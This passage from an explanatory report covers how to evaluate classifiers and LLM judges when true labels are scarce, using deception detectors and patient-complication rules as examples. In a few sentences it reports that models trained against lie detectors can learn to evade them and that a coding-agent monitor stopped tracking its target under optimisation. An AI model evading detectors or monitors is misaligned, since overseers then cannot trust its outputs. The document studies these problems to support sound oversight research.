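The detector flags the same 300 transcripts whichever definition the evaluator uses, but its measured performance changes.

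| Definition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Stated plan | 73% | 96% | 85% |

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a labelling guide with ten innocent explanations to consider, such as an ordinary error or a harmless omission. Under the guide, a case counts as negative unless the evidence clearly favours deception, but a negative label does not certify the response as correct or safe. Applying the same rule to the 200 unlabelled transcripts would lower the specificity in the last row from 96 to 89 percent.

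None of these figures necessarily describes strategic deception. If the models that followed orders were only being obedient, and all 300 transcripts in the second and third groups were real attempts to deceive, the detector would have caught only 100 of the 300.

Differences between real datasets can be even larger. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), baseline ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984 across deception datasets. A detector may also learn features that accompany a proxy. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on narrow sets of contrasting examples seem to rely partly on style, such as hedging and shorter responses. Training on more varied examples helped probes generalise beyond these cues.

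Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test a deception detector without labelling each transcript. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information. But it might only be detecting the opponent's role, so the evaluator would also need to try it on related games.

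A detector that passes such a test may still become unreliable if developers use it in training. Cundy and Gleave found that training a model with a lie detector can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector. Optimisation can therefore make a proxy stop tracking its construct, as happened with one of the monitors for coding agents.

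## Checking and correcting proxy labels with few true ones

Some checks on proxy labels need no true labels, while others need a few hundred reviewed cases. The checks that need the fewest true labels rely on the strongest assumptions or give the least precise results.

### Bounds without true labels

Suppose an end model flags 30 percent of patients, and 20 percent of patients have the complication. At best, the model flags everyone who has it and is wrong only about the remaining flagged patients, who are 10 percent of all patients, so its accuracy is 90 percent. At worst, it flags none of them. It is then wrong about the 30 percent it flagged and the 20 percent it missed, so its accuracy is 50 percent. Its precision is between 0 and 67 percent, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

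Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, use the rules' votes to narrow such bounds. They group the cases by pattern of votes. For each pattern, the label model estimates how many cases are positive, and the analyst counts how many the end model flags. Adding up the best and worst possible results for each pattern gives limits for the whole dataset. The table shows this for 1,000 invented patients and a single rule.

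| | Rule votes positive | Rule votes negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the end model | 230 | 70 | 300 |
| Positive, according to the label model | 175 | 25 | 200 |
| Fewest patients who can be both | 155 | 0 | 155 |
| Most patients who can be both | 175 | 25 | 200 |

In the first column, 230 of the 250 patients are flagged and 175 are positive, so at least 155 must be both. The end model's accuracy is therefore between 81 and 90 percent, a much narrower range than 50 to 90.

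The accuracy of these limits depends on the label model. If 100 of the 250 patients were positive instead of 175, and the other 100 positive patients were in the second column, the correct limits would be 66 and 84 percent. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the error in the limits is at most proportional to the error in the label model, but they don't specify the constant, so an analyst cannot calculate a safety margin from the proof. If the rules share a proxy, the limits can be narrow and wrong. The method also needs the true share of positive cases, which the researchers calculated from true labels in their experiments.

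On a task with four news topics, the bounds ran from 42 to 90 percent, and the model's accuracy on true labels was 76 percent. On a task with nine classes, they ran from 36 to 70 percent, and the accuracy was 56 percent. Both ranges contain the measured accuracy but are too wide to support a decision to deploy. The bounds were much tighter for spam comments and for two video tasks.

The researchers also used the bounds to choose between models. On the two video tasks, choosing the model with the highest lower bound gave an F1 score about five points higher than choosing with 100 true labels. On the three text tasks, the two methods scored within a point of each other. But choosing with the label model's probabilities alone worked almost as well on all five tasks. The bounds are more useful as a warning, because a wide range means a team needs reviewed cases before it can trust the model.

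### Limits from rough error rates

*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which makes no assumption about how the rules' mistakes are related. It starts with approximate error rates for the rules, considers every set of labels that fits those rates, and finds the smallest and largest possible share of positives in any group of cases.

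Suppose a rule flags 200 of 1,000 transcripts and is wrong about at most 120 of the 1,000. All 120 errors could be false alarms, so between 40 and 100 percent of the flagged transcripts are positive. A second rule flags 180 of those 200 and no others, and is wrong about at most 60 of the 1,000. At least 120 of its 180 must be positive, which raises the lower limit for the group of 200 from 40 to 60 percent. The new limit holds even if the two rules make the same kind of mistake.

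The intervals are valid for all groups at once, so they remain valid when an analyst searches many groups for problems. For example, a team might plan to accept every label with a probability above 90 percent. If the interval for those cases runs from 50 to 70 percent, the cut-off is unsafe.

The method still needs some true labels or good prior knowledge. Álvarez and colleagues estimated the rules' error rates from 100 randomly chosen labelled cases per dataset. On a set of animal images, intervals based on the standard errors of these estimates contained the true share in every reported test, and adding rules made the intervals narrower. A hundred random labels would help much less with a rare complication, because one can then learn almost nothing from a rule's overall error rate about the cases it misses.

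### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator often wants only a rate, such as the share of transcripts that contain deception. As in the example of two patient groups, the observed rate is sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. If a judge flags 12 percent of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 80 percent, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

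| Specificity | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.07 / 0.75 | 9.3% |
| 90% | 0.02 / 0.70 | 2.9% |
| 88% | 0 / 0.68 | 0% |
| 85% | −0.03 / 0.65 | −4.6% |

Lowering specificity by five points cuts the estimated rate of deception by more than two-thirds. Sensitivity matters less here: if it were 70 percent instead of 80, with a specificity of 95 percent, the corrected rate would be 10.8 percent. When deception is uncommon, most transcripts are honest, so even a small false-alarm rate among them produces many flags. The negative rate in the last row is impossible, and would mean that the error rates came from too small a sample or do not apply to these transcripts.

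Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* judged transcripts and *θ* is the corrected rate. The specificity *q*₀ comes from *m*₀ honest transcripts that people reviewed, and the sensitivity *q*₁ from *m*₁ deceptive ones.

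Suppose the judge labels 10,000 transcripts, and people review a random sample of 300, of which 28 are deceptive. With a specificity of 95 percent, the corrected rate is 9.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 5.6 to 13.1. The judge's raw rate is 12 percent, with an interval from 11.4 to 12.6, which looks far more precise but excludes the corrected rate. Nearly all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the 300 reviews, so running the judge on another million transcripts would hardly narrow its interval.

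In simulations with 200 reviewed cases, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Lee and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots' answers to those of other chatbots. The intervals contained the true figure in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to tell apart two chatbots of similar quality.

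### Combining machine and human labels

The evaluator with 300 reviewed transcripts could also ignore the judge and report the share that the reviewers found deceptive. The margin of error would be 3.3 points, compared with 3.7 points for the corrected rate, which uses the judge's 10,000 labels.

Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is worth using. Even if a judge with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity labels an unlimited number of cases, the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17 and 83 percent. If sensitivity and specificity are both 85 percent, the corrected rate is never more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on the chatbot comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

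Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same reviews. It starts with the judge's rate on all the transcripts and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's label on the reviewed ones. Suppose the judge flags 12 percent of all transcripts and 13 percent of the 300 reviewed ones, and the reviewers find deception in 10 percent of the 300. The judge's rate was three points too high in the sample, so the estimate is 12 − 3 = 9 percent.

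A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The estimate here is most precise when λ is about 0.6, which gives 10 + 0.6 × (12 − 13) = 9.4 percent. If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the best λ is zero, so the judge does little harm to this estimate. The corrected rate, however, becomes unstable with such a judge because its formula divides by almost zero.

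The table gives approximate margins of error at the 95 percent level for a true rate of 9.3 percent.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Corrected judge rate | 3.7 points |
| Human labels only | 3.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.9 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.6 | 2.5 points |

### How many labels a judge can save

Even with unlimited machine labels, PPI++ still needs human ones. The variance of its estimate is then the variance from human labels alone multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the judge's labels and the reviewers'. For the same precision, PPI++ therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction *r*². In the example, *r*² is 0.45, so 300 reviewed transcripts give the same precision as about 546 would without machine labels. Halving the number of reviews would require a correlation of at least 0.71.

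For yes-or-no labels,

*r*² = *J*² × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where *J* is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A labelling function with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity sounds useful, but for a complication that affects 1 percent of patients, *r*² is only 0.066. It would save less than 7 percent of the chart reviews, because most of the patients it flags don't have the complication.

The formula also implies that a judge saves less than half of the human labels if it is better than chance but right no more often than someone who gives every case the more common label. When that label applies to a share *c* of cases, the judge can save at most 1 − 1/(2*c*) of the human labels. For example, if an AI system answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 80 percent of the time, the judge can save at most 37.5 percent. Evaluators of the strongest models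 are likely to meet this limit, because a judge that is no more capable than the system it grades may be right no more often than that system.

A more sophisticated estimator is unlikely to help. Fiedler notes that one from statistical efficiency theory is equivalent to PPI++ for yes-or-no labels in large samples. A judge that gives graded scores might further reduce the number of true labels needed if its scores distinguish confident verdicts from doubtful ones.

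### Corrections that do not transfer

Prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if the reviewed sample has a different share of positives from the full dataset. Suppose half of the reviewed transcripts are deceptive because the evaluator searched for such cases. The judge, with the same sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 95 percent, flags 42.5 percent of this sample, which is 7.5 points too low. The original method, with λ = 1, therefore adds 7.5 points to the judge's 12 percent for the full dataset and gives 19.5 percent, more than twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 9.3 percent, because it uses the judge's error rates and not the share of positives in the sample. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason.

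But the correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, which may also be false. In the example of two patient groups, the rule had a sensitivity of 80 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B, and it labelled 12.5 percent of group A and 12 percent of group B positive. Applying group A's error rates to both groups gives estimates of 10 percent for A and 9.3 percent for B, so group B still appears to be at lower risk. Using group B's own sensitivity gives 0.07 / 0.35, or 20 percent, which is the correct figure for group B.

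Fiedler found the same problem when comparing two AI models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows the difference estimated using each of two judges, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
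| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Applying the same correction to both models cannot fix a comparison that ranks them in the wrong order. If the judge is assumed to have the same error rates on both models' answers, the specificity terms cancel, and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by *J*. Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction magnified the mistake, turning a difference of −12.7 into one of about −33. On Gemma 3's answers, its *J* was only 0.09, barely better than guessing. PPI++ gave the right direction but exaggerated the difference, and one of its two intervals excluded the true value.

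Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, as it did for both judges in biology, that is a strong reason not to share a correction, but sharing can still be unsafe when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points and the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other. The intervals for both of these accuracy gaps excluded zero. PPI++ with separate samples gave differences of less than one point.

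Separate samples take more work because people must review answers from every new model. A hospital that adopts another hospital's labelling functions faces similar extra work.

### Choosing cases to review when positives are rare

A team that uses the rules to find rare cases also has to review some patients to whom the label model gives a low probability. The table divides 10,000 invented patients into three bands by that probability, with 100 patients reviewed in each.

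| Probability | Patients | True cases | Cases expected in 100 reviews | Weight of each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Middle | 800 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Low | 9,000 | 16 | 0.2 | 90 |

This sample contains about 33 cases, compared with three in a random sample of 300, but its raw figures are misleading. They suggest that 11 percent of patients have the complication and that a classifier flagging only the high band has a sensitivity of 91 percent (30 of 33), although it finds just 60 of the 100 true cases. To correct this, the analyst weights each reviewed patient by the number of patients they represent, so a case in the high band counts as two and one in the low band as 90. Averaged over many such samples, the weighted counts for the three bands equal the true numbers of cases, 60, 24 and 16.

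The estimate from a single sample can still be badly wrong because of the low band. The 100 reviews there have an 84 percent chance of finding no case, and the estimated sensitivity would then typically be about 71 percent (60 / 84). Finding one case would add 90 to the estimated total and reduce the sensitivity to 34 percent (60 / 174). Even finding no cases in 100 reviews is compatible with a rate of up to about 3 percent, or 270 missed patients, which would put sensitivity at 17 percent. The team therefore needs to review more patients in this band than its low yield seems to justify. It could also divide the band further using evidence that the rules ignore, such as an unplanned move to intensive care, and review more of the patients with that evidence.

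Weights work only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. They cannot correct a sample like Vanderbilt's development set, because the team added only the visits with the highest probabilities to it.

The best mix also depends on what the team wants to estimate. If a judge has 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and the corrected rate is 9.3 percent, reviewing 150 deceptive and 150 honest transcripts leaves a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. A random sample of 300 reduces it to 3.7 points because it includes more honest transcripts. The largest source of uncertainty is how often the judge wrongly flags those. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the reviews, the team would review about 64 deceptive and 236 honest transcripts, which is hardly better than the random sample here.

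A team can also use reviewed cases for other purposes, for example to identify which of CARE's factors represents quality or to choose a model's settings. The dispute over clean validation data is about choosing settings. After any such use, the team needs fresh cases for the final check, because its choices will partly fit chance features of the first set.

### Reviewers with more than one reasonable answer

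All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where several labels are reasonable.

Suppose 100 people must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is right, 30 think only "no" is right, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 all choose "no", the comment gets 30 percent "yes". A second comment, for which 30 people think only "yes" is right and 70 think only "no" is right, gets the same result. Yet 70 percent of the raters would accept "yes" for the first comment and only 30 percent would for the second. Neither the majority label nor the full distribution of votes shows this difference.

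Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot recover which answers raters would have accepted, even when raters make no careless mistakes, unless the form has an option for each possible combination of answers. Adding "both are reasonable" would be enough here. In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

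They then compared five LLM judges on a public dataset of comments. The dataset contains only forced choices, so they had to assume how many of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The table shows how often a judge agreed with the raters about whether a comment counted as toxic.

| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority label | Best of the five judges |
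|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 66% | 66% |
| 20% | 68% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

At 30 percent, the usual method picked a judge that did 34 percent worse than the best one (0.55 against 0.84). At 20 percent or less, it picked the best judge. The result therefore depends on the percentage, which nobody measured. The alternatives also failed in some cases. A measure based on every acceptable answer was close to the best at 30 and 40 percent, but at zero it selected Mistral Small, which matched the raters on only 6 percent of comments. The same judge matched them on all comments at 40 percent, as one would expect from a judge that called nearly everything toxic.

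An evaluator can replace the assumption with data by asking some raters to mark every answer they would accept. In the study of emergency patients, a form with separate options for "the notes do not say" and "either answer is reasonable" would have shown how many of the uncertain cases could be resolved with better records.

### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Even when nobody can observe the construct, an analyst can test for a particular unwanted explanation of a model's predictions. In psychology, a measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture constructs it was not meant to measure. A depression questionnaire, for example, should not mainly measure anxiety. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test. The analyst chooses one or more permissible proxies, which are reasonable stand-ins for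 the construct, and an impermissible proxy, which the model should not be predicting. The model passes if it predicts every permissible proxy better than the impermissible one.

Suppose a tool for detecting depression flags 200 of 1,000 patients. Two hundred patients have a diagnosis of depression, and 200 have chronic pain.

| | Depression diagnosis | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients | 60% | 65% |
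| Share of other patients | 10% | 8.75% |
| Mean squared error | 0.120 | 0.109 |

The tool predicts chronic pain slightly better than it predicts depression. The first column alone makes it look useful, since flagged patients are six times as likely to have depression. To make the comparison fair, the analyst first recalibrates the tool's output for each outcome, so that a flag means a 60 percent chance of depression in the first column and a 65 percent chance of pain in the other.

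The test starts from the assumption that the model fails, and the data have to provide strong evidence against this. A pass is therefore informative, but a failure may only mean that the sample was too small. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed when the impermissible proxy was gender but not when it was race. The developers therefore could not rule out that the model was predicting race, and should look again at what they asked it to predict.

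The same test could help check deception detectors, with an order to lie in the prompt as the impermissible proxy. The hypothetical detector in the previous section might rely on this proxy, because its balanced accuracy was highest for labels based on such an order.

The result depends on which proxies the analyst treats as permissible and impermissible. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined was racially biased, but it would probably pass with cost as the permissible proxy and race as the impermissible one, because it predicted costs well. An analyst who treated illness as permissible and cost as impermissible might have found the problem, but would already have had to doubt that cost was a good measure of need.
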